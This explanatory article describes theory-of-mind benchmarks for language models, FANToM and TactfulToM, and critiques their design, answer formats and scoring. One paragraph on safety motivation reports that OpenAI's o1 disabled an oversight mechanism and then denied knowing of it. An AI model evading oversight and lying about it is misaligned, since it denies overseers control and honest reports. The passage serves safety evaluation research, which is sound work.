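# Theory of mind tests for language models: questions about who knows what, who can lie and who can detect a lie

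## Background: false beliefs, white lies and why one question is not enough

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists have since studied it in children. More recently, researchers have begun to give similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one kind of test, researchers give the model a written conversation in which some characters miss things that others hear, then ask it a fixed set of questions about who knows and believes what. A 2025 version adds questions about who is in a position to lie and who could notice the lie.

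Researchers do not all use "theory of mind" in the same sense. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked about 45 experts to agree on definitions. The panel recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability to attribute mental states, and "theory of mind" for the narrower practice of using everyday psychological knowledge and rules of thumb to think about minds. Researchers working on language models mostly still use "theory of mind" in the older sense, to mean the general ability.

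### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known test is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble to the box. Someone who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally could know. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that children can have a fully explicit understanding of such cases by the age of four.

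The story also shows the difference between knowledge and belief. Anne put the marble in the box, so she knows it is there. Sally wrongly believes it is in the basket. Her belief doesn't count as knowledge because knowledge has to be true. A neighbour who has never heard of the marble is simply ignorant, with neither knowledge nor a false belief about it.

Chen and colleagues define the order of a question as the number of mental states the respondent has to attribute to answer it. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question because it concerns what Sally believes about the world. "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is second-order because it concerns what Anne believes about Sally's belief.

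In the original story, both questions have the same answer, the basket, so a respondent who has worked out only Sally's belief will get the second-order question right by accident. If Sally instead watches through the keyhole without Anne noticing, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will still think Sally will look in the basket. Only a version like this shows whether the respondent distinguishes Sally's belief from Anne's belief about it.

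### White lies

A white lie is a deliberate falsehood told to spare someone's feelings or keep social harmony. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation among four people about food. While Pearl is away on a phone call, Jamey tells Marithza that upscale restaurants get expensive and that a cozy diner is better. Pearl returns and suggests that they all try a new Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey replies that it sounds amazing but work gets in the way.

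Pearl now has a false belief, as Sally did after missing an event. Pearl missed the remarks about expensive restaurants and then heard a falsehood that would have been much harder to tell if Pearl had been in the room. To understand the exchange, a reader has to see that Jamey's statement is false and that Jamey meant it kindly.

Economists use the term more broadly. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) counts any lie that benefits another person as a white lie, whether or not it spares their feelings. The standard typology comes from *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012). An altruistic white lie helps someone else at the liar's expense, and a Pareto white lie helps both. People evidently weigh the lying itself as well as the gains, since a large fraction of participants in Erat and Gneezy's experiments were reluctant to tell even a Pareto lie. A smaller but not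 negligible fraction were willing to tell an altruistic lie that cost them a little and helped the other person a lot.

Liu and colleagues adopt the typology but loosen it slightly. They call a lie altruistic if the liar tells it purely for the other person's benefit, whether or not the liar loses anything. Telling a child that Santa is real therefore counts, although it is hard to say what the adult loses. Lies that get the liar out of a social obligation count as Pareto lies. Jamey's excuse is one of these, because it spares Pearl a remark about the choice of restaurant and spares Jamey the bill. The distinction matters when a test includes a question about why somebody lied, because an answer that mentions only kindness leaves out the liar's own benefit from a Pareto lie.

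### Two requirements for a test

A task can look like a test of theory of mind and measure something else. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic psychological tests and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state, and some do not require representing any mental state at all. In the widely used Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, for example, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that fits the expression. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, note that several researchers consider this test closer to emotion recognition than to theory of mind.

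Designers of tests for language models have taken two requirements from Quesque and Rossetti.

The first requirement, non-merging, is that the character's belief must differ from the respondent's own. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fails this requirement. Two people both believe that the television remote is on the sofa. If one of them says that the other believes it is on the sofa, nobody can tell whether the speaker thought about the other person or reported their own belief.

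It is not obvious what "the respondent's own belief" means when the respondent is a language model, and Kim and colleagues do not attribute a point of view to models. Instead, they give the model the entire conversation, including everything that a character missed. To answer for the character, the model has to set aside the parts the character missed, much as a child who saw the marble being moved has to set that knowledge aside to answer for someone who did not see it.

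The second requirement, mentalizing, is that no simpler process should be able to explain a right answer. If a story states outright that Carlos did not see someone move the apple and so does not know where it is, a model that answers "no" when asked whether Carlos knows where the apple is may have only found that sentence and matched the words. Designers worry most about this shortcut because language models are very good at word matching. Kim and colleagues therefore write wrong answers that share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so that a model that relies on overlap will choose wrongly. Liu and colleagues, who call this requirement "non-mentalising" after what it rules out, similarly write plausible wrong options, or distractors. They also leave out descriptions of faces and gestures, because saying that a character looks surprised would reveal the answer.

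The Sally-Anne story does well by these standards, at least for children. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* reports that Quesque and Rossetti accept false-belief tasks as an adequate measure. A language model's training text, however, may contain the story and its answer many times. Kim and colleagues suggest that this could explain some earlier successes on famous tests, and it is one reason to write new material.

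### Why one right answer proves little

The running example in Kim and colleagues is a conversation about a dog. Kailey leaves to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally keep talking, and it comes up that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever. When Kailey comes back, what breed would she think the dog is?

Suppose the model must choose between "Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever" and "Kailey does not know the breed", and it correctly picks the second. It may have worked out that Kailey was absent at the crucial moment, or it may have guessed, with an even chance of being right. It may also tend to choose the more cautious option, which would give the right answer here and in every similar item without considering Kailey at all.

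Further questions about the same fact help to separate these explanations. If the model also has to say who knows that Linda has a golden retriever, the cautious leaning no longer helps, because David and Sally do know and the model must include them. Guessing is also less likely to succeed. Asking whether each of four characters knows the fact, and whether each could answer a question about it, adds eight yes-or-no questions to the two-option belief question. A model that tossed a coin for all nine would get them all right about once in 512 attempts.

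Contradictory answers are more telling than lucky guesses. If a model answers that Kailey does not know the breed, and then lists her among the people who know that Linda has a golden retriever, its answers cannot reflect a consistent account of what Kailey knows. Kim and colleagues call this pattern "illusory" theory of mind: the model answers some questions correctly and fails others that require the same reasoning. They also looked for it because language models' answers vary a good deal with the wording of the prompt, so a model that succeeds with one wording may fail with another. Scoring questions together predates their benchmark. Chen and colleagues trace it to ToMi, a set of template-made stories from 2019, in which a story counted as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly.

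A model could answer consistently without representing anybody's belief, for example by applying one mechanical rule to every question, such as listing whoever spoke shortly before and after the key sentence. A model may also draw the right inference but be marked wrong because it left one name out of a list. A set of questions rules out many more explanations for a model's score than a single question can, but more than one explanation still remains.

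### FANToM and TactfulToM

Most of the question types used for conversations of this kind come from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that researchers use to compare models.

FANToM, by Kim and colleagues, contains 256 English conversations and about 10,000 questions. The conversations are small talk among several characters, some of whom leave and come back while the others go on talking. This creates information asymmetry, meaning that some characters have received information that others have not. Kim and colleagues chose conversation over narrative because narrators tend to include hints like the one about Carlos, while people who are chatting rarely mention what someone else failed to see. To their knowledge, FANToM was the first conversation-based theory of mind benchmark for language models. Its central cases involve ignorance more than error, as with Kailey, who has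 not heard about the dog.

TactfulToM, by Liu and colleagues, also has characters who leave and return, but it adds a white lie to every conversation, so that one character hears something false. It has fewer conversations (100) and about 6,700 questions. An earlier benchmark, ToMBench, had only 20 items on white lies, which Liu and colleagues considered too few for a reliable result, and none used dialogue. TactfulToM reuses FANToM's question types, takes two more from Strange Stories (a 1994 test by the psychologist Francesca Happé), and introduces two new ones about lying.

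The examples below use Linda's dog and Jamey's excuse, with the wording slightly simplified.

| Question type | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | What is the breed of Linda's dog? |
| Information accessibility | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? |
| Answerability | "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" Who knows the correct answer to this question? |
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? |
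| Comprehension | Jamey told Pearl that work gets in the way at the weekend. Was that true? |
| Justification | Why did Jamey say that to Pearl? |
| Lie ability | Which belief about what Pearl knows puts Jamey in a position to tell the lie? |
| Lie detectability | Who knows whether what Jamey told Pearl was true? |

The fact question is the only one that doesn't ask about what anyone knows or believes. It checks that the model can find the information in the first place, since a model that cannot say what breed the dog is will be unlikely to work out who knows the breed. The information-accessibility and answerability questions look nearly identical, but by design only the first gives the model the fact. To answer the second, the model must find the fact before it can say who knows it.

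### Why anyone wants the measurement

An assistant that deals with several people has to keep track of who has heard what. A message to a patient's relative, for example, must account for whether the relative has learned the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues mention tutoring, medical consultation and caregiving as areas where a model should also recognise a white lie and the feelings behind it. They do not argue that models should tell such lies, and they leave open how far a model should copy human tact when it involves deception.

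Safety researchers are interested because deceiving someone on purpose requires some idea of what that person knows. A false denial, for example, works only on a listener who has not seen the evidence. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) start from tests in which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research observed OpenAI's model o1 disabling an oversight mechanism and later denying any knowledge of it. They propose theory of mind tests as part of safety evaluation, to help decide whether such a denial is a learned pattern of text or reflects something more like intent. A high score on these reading-comprehension tests would show that a model can work out what somebody else does not know, which is one ingredient of deception. Other evidence would be needed to show whether the model used that ability in a particular case, or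 is inclined to use it at all.

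## Building a conversation in which who knows what is fixed

The question "Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever?" has one right answer only if the conversation makes clear who heard about the dog. Real conversations often leave this unclear, because people half-listen, ask a friend afterwards what they missed, or knew the thing already. FANToM and TactfulToM avoid the problem by having characters leave the conversation and return, so that whether a character knows something depends only on whether they were there when it came up.

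### One absence in FANToM

Kim and colleagues first choose which characters will be absent for part of a conversation, then identify what they missed once the conversation is written. They divide a topic such as pets into subtopics such as breed and favourite food, and have InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, write small talk on one subtopic after another. A conversation starts with two or three characters and can have up to five at once. For each new subtopic, they pick characters at random to leave or join, and give anyone who leaves one of 64 ready-made reasons, such as an expiring parking meter.

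When a character comes back, Kim and colleagues show GPT-4 the conversation before and after the return and ask what came up only before it. GPT-4 did this better when they inserted a line marking the return. GPT-4 then writes three questions about the information the character missed. These are the fact questions, and the rest of the set depends on them.

This divides the characters into those who heard a piece of information and those who didn't. Kailey missed the breed of the dog, and the other three heard it. In the conversation about the restaurant, a single absence could also hide something from Pearl, but it would not produce a character who knows that Jamey's excuse is false and doesn't know why he made it. To create such a character, somebody has to decide, before the dialogue is written, what each character will hear.

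### The seed story and its three items

Each TactfulToM conversation is therefore based on a seed story, a short outline that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand. They collected examples of white lies from interviews, social media and other online sources, and wrote each one as a white-lie triplet, which consists of the real reason for lying, the lie and the truth. Graduate students then checked that the three items fit together.

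The paper's example comes from Strange Stories. The truth is that Helen wanted a rabbit, but her parents gave her encyclopedias. The lie is her reply that the present is just what she wanted, and the real reason for the lie is that she does not want to hurt her parents' feelings.

Keeping the items separate is useful because a person can know one without the others. A brother who had heard Helen ask for a rabbit would know that her reply was false, but he might still think she was being sarcastic or trying to get a second present.

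### How openly the conversation contradicts the lie

In Helen's story, the truth directly contradicts what she says. Liu and colleagues vary this across conversations, using three levels of falsifiability. Their example is a person who turns down an invitation by claiming to have a reservation that evening.

- At level 1, the conversation contains a truth that contradicts the lie: the person has no reservation.
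- At level 2, it contains a truth that sits badly with the lie but does not strictly contradict it: the person hasn't decided what to do that evening. Someone could have a reservation and still be undecided about using it.
- At level 3, it contains no truth at all. The reader has only the real reason, which is that the person wants to decline without hurting anyone's feelings.

Liu and colleagues intend these as steps of increasing difficulty. At level 1, a model can find the lie by noticing two contradictory statements, and only then needs to consider the motive. At level 3, it must infer the lie from the motive.

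Not every seed story can appear at all three levels. Some make no sense unless the truth is revealed, and others don't work with an ambiguous version of it. The levels therefore contain partly different stories, so a gap in scores between level 1 and level 3 could come from the difference in stories as well as from the missing truth.

### Four roles and the answers that follow from them

The next step is to decide who has access to which item. Each conversation has four roles.

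| Role | Real reason | Truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | yes | yes | yes |
| Accomplice | yes | yes | yes |
| Observer | no | yes | no |
| Target | no | no | yes |

The liar and the accomplice know the same things. In some conversations, which Liu and colleagues call multi-liar scenarios, the accomplice also tells the lie. The observer knows the truth but doesn't know that anyone has said otherwise, and the target has heard only the lie.

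The table is correct only if nobody brings in relevant knowledge from outside the conversation. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues specify that the characters have never discussed any part of the triplet before the conversation starts, and that only the liar may know it in advance.

Once the roles are set, they determine the answers to most questions, so no one has to interpret the dialogue. A program can fill in a template with the names and the three items. Combining the published templates with the access table gives these answers for the reservation story at level 1.

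| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Fact: who discussed the real reason? | Liar, accomplice |
| Fact: who discussed the truth? | Liar, accomplice, observer |
| Information accessibility and answerability, for the real reason | Liar, accomplice |
| Information accessibility and answerability, for the truth | Liar, accomplice, observer |
| First-order belief: what does the target believe about the real reason? | The target is unaware of it |
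| Second-order belief: what does the liar believe about the target's belief? | The liar believes that the target is unaware of the real reason |
| Comprehension: was the statement about the reservation true? | No |
| Justification: why did the liar say it? | To decline without hurting the target's feelings |
| Lie ability: which belief puts the liar in a position to tell the lie? | The liar believes that the target is unaware of the real reason |
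| Lie detectability: who knows whether the statement was true? | Liar, accomplice, observer |

Only the comprehension and justification answers come directly from the triplet. All the others depend on who was present for what. Even the answers to the fact questions do, because the template's fact questions are about who discussed an item, whereas FANToM's are about the item itself, such as the breed of the dog.

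The observer belongs in the last row despite never hearing the lie, because anyone who knows that the liar has no reservation can tell whether "I have a reservation" is true, no matter who says it or when. The answer is different at other levels. At level 3 the conversation doesn't include the truth, so there are no questions about the truth and the observer has no basis for judging the lie. At level 2 the answer depends on how much one infers from an undecided evening.

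### Five kinds of white lie

Liu and colleagues sort the seed stories into five classes by motive. The mistake-hiding example below is invented; the others come from the paper.

| Class | Share of conversations | Who benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social evasion | 36% | Both sides | Jamey says he has to work, to get out of dinner at a restaurant |
| Mistake hiding | 25% | Both sides | Someone who has lost a friend's present says it is safe at home |
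| Confidence enhancement | 16% | The listener | David tells Lily, who is struggling with music theory, that she is very talented at music |
| Emotional soothing | 14% | The listener | An adult gives a gentle, symbolic account of a death |
| Imagination preservation | 9% | The listener | An adult tells a child that Santa is real |

Pareto lies, which benefit the liar too, therefore make up 61% of the conversations.

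The two smallest classes cause their own difficulties. Most models will have learned in training that Santa is not real, so a correct answer to "Was that true?" is weak evidence that the model followed the dialogue and no evidence that it kept track of who heard what.

The idea of access is hard to apply to emotional soothing. Suppose the family hides her grandmother's death from Lynn because the news would make her very sad. Other characters can discuss this while she is away, but it makes little sense to ask whether Lynn has access to her own future sadness, as if it were a fact she had missed by leaving the room. Liu and colleagues say that they leave out the information-accessibility and lie-ability questions in such cases. Their results still include scores on both question types for this class, so they evidently did not leave out every such question.

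### Writing the dialogue in four steps

Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to turn the seed story, which is only an outline, into a conversation. They give the model a separate prompt for each of four parts. They take the characters' names from the most popular fifth of US birth names and the reasons for leaving from a longer version of FANToM's list.

1. All four characters talk about some everyday topic. The prompt states how they are related, for example as two parents, their child, and an aunt or uncle.
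2. The target and the observer leave. The liar and the accomplice go on talking, and the real reason comes up.
3. The observer returns and the truth comes up. Then the observer leaves again.
4. The target returns. A situation arises that calls for the lie, and the liar tells it, in some conversations together with the accomplice.

The prompts forbid characters from summarizing the conversation for someone who has just returned, because an accomplice who did so would tell the observer what the observer is meant not to know. They also forbid stage directions, so characters have to say themselves that they are leaving or that they are back. These announcements are the reader's only evidence of who was present.

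Liu and colleagues do not ask GPT-4o for a white lie in any of the four prompts, because they had found in preliminary experiments that it was poor at detecting them. A model that misidentifies white lies would write conversations containing the same errors, and the test would then give other models credit for making the same mistake. GPT-4o only has to write two people chatting about expensive restaurants and, later, one of them saying that he has to work. The people who wrote the triplet have already decided that these two things together make a white lie.

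The answers come from the triplet and the roles, so they stay the same even if GPT-4o misinterprets what it is writing, but the dialogue may still fail to give each item to the right characters. GPT-4o also sees the earlier parts when it writes the later ones, so it could infer what Jamey is up to. Liu and colleagues noticed that the quality dropped in the later parts. They typically needed three or four attempts at each part after the opening, and chose the version that sounded most natural while keeping each item among the characters who were supposed to hear it.

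### Jamey's excuse, part by part

Liu and colleagues publish in full only the conversation in which Jamey declines Pearl's invitation. Jamey is the liar, Marithza the accomplice, Donyae the observer and Pearl the target.

| Part | Who is present | What comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jamey, Marithza, Donyae, Pearl | Favourite cuisines, and a plan for a cooking night |
| 2 | Jamey, Marithza | Upscale restaurants are stiff and expensive, and Jamey prefers a cosy diner |
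| 3 | Jamey, Marithza, Donyae | The cooking night could be at someone's house, and Donyae might make enchiladas |
| 4 | Jamey, Marithza, Pearl | Pearl suggests a new Italian restaurant that weekend, and Jamey says he has to work |

Donyae leaves after the first part to submit some papers, and Pearl leaves to make a phone call. At the end of the third part, Donyae leaves again to prepare for a meeting and so never hears the excuse.

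The lie reaches Jamey, Marithza and Pearl, as the access table requires. The truth should come up in the third part, but no line in the conversation says that Jamey is free that weekend, so no character hears it. By the definitions above, this makes it a level 3 conversation and leaves Donyae, the observer, with nothing to observe. Readers may also be unable to recognise the excuse as a lie, which matters for the comprehension question.

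According to the published answer to the justification question, Jamey's real reason is that he wants to decline politely without making Pearl feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant. Nobody says anything like this in the second part, because Pearl has not suggested a restaurant yet and Jamey has no invitation to decline. Marithza hears that he finds upscale places expensive. When Pearl makes the suggestion, Marithza can work out the rest, as a reader can, but she would be inferring it without having heard it.

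This affects the scoring. If an information-accessibility question includes the full real reason, the access table lists Jamey and Marithza as the people who know it. A strict reader could answer that only Jamey knows, because he never told anyone that he wanted to spare Pearl's feelings, and the benchmark would count that answer as wrong. The conversation about Lily's music avoids this problem because one speaker gives the motive while Lily is away, saying that she could really excel with some encouragement.

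The conversation does not fully follow the ban on summaries either. When Donyae asks what happened in the meantime, Marithza replies that she and Jamey thought a house would be a fun and cosy place for the cooking night. When Pearl returns, Jamey jokes that they have been talking about turning their houses into five-star restaurants. Both remarks tell the listener something about a part of the conversation they missed, and the real reason stays hidden only because neither remark mentions money.

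Marithza is an accomplice only by the table's definition. She doesn't reveal what she knows, but she also says nothing to support the excuse, and she happily accepts Pearl's invitation for herself.

### Size and checks

The 100 conversations in TactfulToM are long for this kind of test, averaging 32.6 turns against 24.5 for FANToM. Each turn averages 33 tokens (words or parts of words), so a typical conversation has about 1,100 tokens. Each conversation has about 67 questions, largely because the same question appears in more than one answer format and some questions appear once for each character.

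The published scores seem to be based on fewer than 100 conversations. Liu and colleagues do not state how many conversations are at each level, but their percentages fit 34 at level 1, 27 at level 2 and 23 at level 3, or 84 in total. The percentages for the five classes also fit a total of 84, with 7 conversations for emotional soothing instead of 14, and 16 for mistake hiding instead of 25. The paper does not explain the difference. It matters most for emotional soothing, where one conversation can change a model's score on the comprehension question by 14 percentage points.

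To check the finished conversations, Liu and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They gave 79 candidates three dialogues, two of which had some sentences out of order, and asked them to identify the incoherent ones and explain what was wrong. They kept 21 of the candidates. Three annotators read each conversation and judged whether it was coherent, safe and authentic as a white lie. At least one annotator objected to 7 of the 100 conversations, but a majority never objected to any of them, so Liu and colleagues kept all 100.

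The check supports the claim that the conversations read naturally, but it gives much less support to the access table. The entry test selected annotators who notice scrambled sentences, and nobody asked them to confirm that the observer had learned the truth or that the accomplice had heard the real reason. The restaurant conversation passed without revealing the truth, which is correct if it belongs to level 3, but annotators would have had no reason to object if it had been meant for level 1.

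Kim and colleagues checked their conversations in much the same way. Their 32 annotators objected to 10 of the 256, again never by a majority, and the researchers revised all ten. The annotators also checked the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and about 8.6% of the question sets were thrown out because of errors. FANToM needed this check more, because GPT-4 wrote its answers. Still, the number of errors shows how easily an answer can fail to match its conversation, and in TactfulToM the annotators judged only the conversations.

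Liu and colleagues gave 15 of the question sets to 12 participants, who averaged over 85% on every question type they answered. This offers some reassurance about the answer key, because careful readers would have disagreed with it more often if many of its answers were wrong. The sample is too small to rule out errors in particular conversations.

### What the design leaves out

Real people usually know something about each other before they start talking. Kim and colleagues exclude such knowledge by having their characters meet for the first time at a social event, and they list the lack of other relationships as a limitation. TactfulToM includes friends, relatives and colleagues, but its characters start the conversation without the knowledge such people would normally have, apart from what the liar knows.

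Liu and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation. In ordinary life, an old friend of Jamey's might know that he never works at weekends, or that he has been short of money, and would see through the excuse without having heard any of the earlier conversation. Pearl might have known not to suggest the restaurant. The access table leaves out this kind of knowledge, and could not include it without giving up the rule that knowing means having been present.

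A test can also penalise a sensible answer if it states a relationship between characters but ignores what that relationship usually implies. Suppose two parents are hiding a grandmother's death from their child, and an aunt is also in the conversation. Most people would assume that the aunt knows about the death. A model that assumes the same would be marked wrong if the aunt was out of the room when the death came up, because the table would list her as not knowing. The model might have followed the conversation perfectly well and gone wrong only in what it assumed about families.

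Both benchmarks are also only in English. Liu and colleagues point out that communication is more indirect in some languages and cultures, and that people there may reason about white lies differently. Where "I have to work" is the polite way to say no, Pearl would understand that Jamey was declining and might not form the false belief about his weekend that the questions depend on.

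## Answer formats and scoring rules

A model's score depends on the answer format as well as on what the model has understood. Suppose a model works out that Linda and David know the breed of Linda's dog and that Kailey doesn't, but wrongly decides that Sally doesn't know either. It gets three out of four answers right if it answers yes or no for each character, but scores zero if it has to list everyone who knows, because its list leaves out Sally.

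### Four formats

| Format | What the model gives | Question types | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One option | Belief; in TactfulToM also fact, comprehension, justification and lie ability | 50% with two options, 25% with four |
| Binary | Yes or no for each character | Information accessibility, answerability, lie detectability | 50% |
| List | The name of every character who qualifies | Same as binary | About 6% with four characters |
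| Free response | A sentence in the model's own words | Fact and belief; in TactfulToM also comprehension and justification | Depends on the grading |

FANToM's multiple-choice questions have two options, while the published examples of Liu and colleagues' lie-ability and justification questions have four. For list questions, the chance level is 1 in 16, the rate at which a model would get all four characters right by tossing a coin for each.

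Most questions appear both with and without answer options, because the options can help. A model that would not mention Pearl's feelings in its own answer may still choose correctly when one of the options mentions them. Lie ability is the exception and is tested only with multiple choice.

A model that always gives the same answer can beat chance on yes-or-no questions. When three of four characters know about the dog, a model that always answers "yes" is right 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore use a weighted F1 score, which is an average of separate scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by how often each answer is correct. This only partly corrects the problem, since the model that always answers "yes" still gets about 64%. Liu and colleagues use plain accuracy.

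### Why list scores are lower

Suppose a model judges each character correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent. It would score 85% on yes-or-no questions but only 52% (0.85⁴) on list questions about four characters, because all four judgements must be right. To score 85% on the lists, it would have to judge each character correctly about 96% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, since a model that overlooks Kailey's return may misjudge several characters at once. An accuracy of 85% per character can give a list score anywhere from 40%, if no two errors fall in the same list, to 85%, if every list with an error has all its characters wrong.

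In TactfulToM, the relation between yes-or-no scores and list scores varies by model. On information-accessibility questions about social-evasion lies, GPT-4o gets 76% of the yes-or-no answers and 34% of the lists right, close to the 33% of lists expected if its errors were independent. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gets 66% and 41%, although independent errors would give only 18% of lists. The comparison is rough because the yes-or-no questions seem to cover fewer than three characters per list, but a list score clearly can't be converted into a yes-or-no score by a formula.

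The strict rule is meant to keep a model from earning credit by naming everyone in the conversation. That answer would include all the characters who know, so a rule with partial credit would reward it.

### The all-correct score

Kim and colleagues also score FANToM's questions in sets. Each set contains every question about the same piece of information, and the all-correct score is the share of sets in which the model answers every question correctly. One version of the score covers all six combinations of question type and format, and another leaves out the free-response belief question.

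With four characters, the full version requires twelve right answers: two about belief, two lists, and eight yes-or-no answers. A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all twelve right in only 54% of sets. A model that keeps track of Kailey's absence should do better, because all twelve answers depend on the same understanding.

The all-correct score penalises contradictory answers about what a character knows, but it penalises a single slip or a reply that the scoring program can't read just as heavily. A low score, like the 27% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with chain-of-thought prompting, therefore doesn't on its own show that a model contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues check for contradictions separately by measuring whether the answers about each character agree.

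Liu and colleagues report no all-correct score for their questions about who knows what. So if a model gets 80% on each of two question types, their results do not show whether it answered both types correctly for the same conversations.

### Grading free answers

In both benchmarks, a grader matches each free answer to the closest prepared option. A meaningless answer can therefore still be marked right by chance, because one of the options is always closest. If such answers spread evenly over the options, about half will be marked right when there are two options, and about a quarter when there are four.

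One method, embedding similarity, turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then compares the lists. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it may miss a "not" that reverses the meaning. Kim and colleagues also found that nonsense, such as a character's name repeated many times, could be rated closer to the right answer than to the wrong one.

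They therefore also report token F1, a measure of word overlap, for the answers that pass the similarity test. It combines the share of the model's words that appear in the prepared answer with the share of the prepared answer's words that appear in the model's. If the prepared answer is "Kailey does not know the breed", the correct reply "She has no idea" scores 0% because it shares no words with it, while the wrong reply "Kailey does know the breed" scores 91%.

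Liu and colleagues use both methods and add a language model, DeepSeek-V3, as judge. A judge can handle paraphrase and negation, but it may favour answers phrased like its own, and DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the models tested. It may also be a poor judge of white lies, since it got only 45 of 84 comprehension questions right when it answered directly.

The three methods give quite different results. Of 84 free answers that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave to the justification question, word overlap counts 8 as correct, embedding similarity 16 and the judge 21. GPT-4o ranks second of four models by word overlap and last by the judge's grades. Liu and colleagues do not report comparing any of the methods with human grading, so it is hard to tell which is most accurate. Most of the scores are close to 25%, which is what random sentences might get.

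### "Let's think step by step"

For list questions, Liu and colleagues instruct the model to give only the required names, separated by commas, "with nothing else". For chain-of-thought prompting, where the model is asked to reason before it answers, they keep this instruction and add "Let's think step by step". The two instructions conflict, because a model can't write out its reasoning and also give only the names.

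The table below gives the results for the information-accessibility questions, combined across the five classes of white lie. It uses 140 list questions and 373 yes-or-no questions, the smallest numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Model | List, direct | List, step by step | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 14% | 74% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 51% | 66% | 82% |
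| Qwen2.5 | 25% | 14% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3 | 22% | 1% | 74% | 67% |

Llama-3.3, a model from Meta, drops from 31 correct lists to one. It still answers 67% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get about 20% of the lists right at that accuracy. On the answerability lists, it also drops from 40 correct answers to one.

The likely explanation is that the models did not keep to the required format. If the scoring program collects every name in a reply, a paragraph that explains why Pearl does not know something will count as naming Pearl. A yes-or-no answer is easier to extract because the program has to find only one word. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they don't state how their program extracts answers or how many replies it failed to process.

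Step-by-step reasoning may also have changed the answers themselves. Kim and colleagues found that it made models less likely to list characters who lacked the information, but made most of them more likely to leave out characters who had it. One such omission makes the whole list wrong. Omissions would also lower the yes-or-no score, but GPT-4o's rose while its list score fell by two thirds. Llama-3.3's yes-or-no score did fall, so some of its loss may reflect worse answers. The prompt's wording alone probably caused neither loss, since Kim and colleagues used the same words and found that scores improved overall.

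This matters for one of the main findings about TactfulToM. Liu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps GPT-4o little and sometimes makes it worse, especially at detecting lies. They rely on list scores for the lie-detection questions. On the yes-or-no questions in the table, the same prompting raises GPT-4o's score by 8 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 16.

Their breakdown by falsifiability level seems to have the same problem. The rows are labeled only "GPT-4o" and "DeepSeek", but the totals match the chain-of-thought results. GPT-4o's comprehension scores, for example, add up to 60 correct answers out of 84, compared with 46 when it answered directly. Any list scores in that breakdown may therefore partly reflect lost formatting. Someone with the original replies could check this quickly by scoring only the final line of each.

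### How precise the scores are

The published percentages imply that there were 84 comprehension questions. With that many questions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, although comparisons are somewhat more precise than this margin suggests because all the models answer the same questions.

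The scores for single classes are much less certain. On the seven comprehension questions about emotional soothing, a model that gets four right scores 57%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Even a model that gets all seven right could plausibly have a true rate as low as 59%.

Having more questions can also make a score look more precise than it is. The 373 yes-or-no questions come from the same 84 conversations, so one badly written conversation can affect several answers.

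### The human baselines

Liu and colleagues had two or three of their 12 participants answer each of the 15 question sets. Participants scored 92% on the comprehension question, which is consistent with 35 correct answers out of 38. If those 38 answers were independent, the uncertainty range would be about 79% to 98%, but the true range is wider because the answers concern only 15 conversations.

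The comparison with the models may also favour the humans. The humans answered the comprehension question with yes or no, while the published model scores are for multiple choice. The human score on information-accessibility lists is 89.50%, which requires at least 181 answers, but fifteen conversations with at most three respondents and two lists each could produce only 90 lists. Liu and colleagues may have averaged the human scores in some other way, but the simplest explanation is that they gave people credit for each character separately.

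If so, the human list scores are not comparable with the models'. If people's errors were independent, 91% per character on lists for detecting lies would mean that they got about 68% of four-character lists entirely right. That would still be well above the models' list scores, but the gap would be smaller than it appears.

FANToM's human baseline comes from 11 student volunteers, who answered 32 sets of questions, with one person per set. They got 28 sets (87.5%) entirely right, which is consistent with a true rate between about 71% and 96%. Kim and colleagues didn't ask people the yes-or-no questions because they considered them redundant after the lists. A student therefore needed three right answers to complete a set, while a model also had to get every yes-or-no question right. Skipping those questions was a fair way to save the volunteers' time, but it made the all-correct score easier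 for people to achieve.

### Irregularities in the published scores

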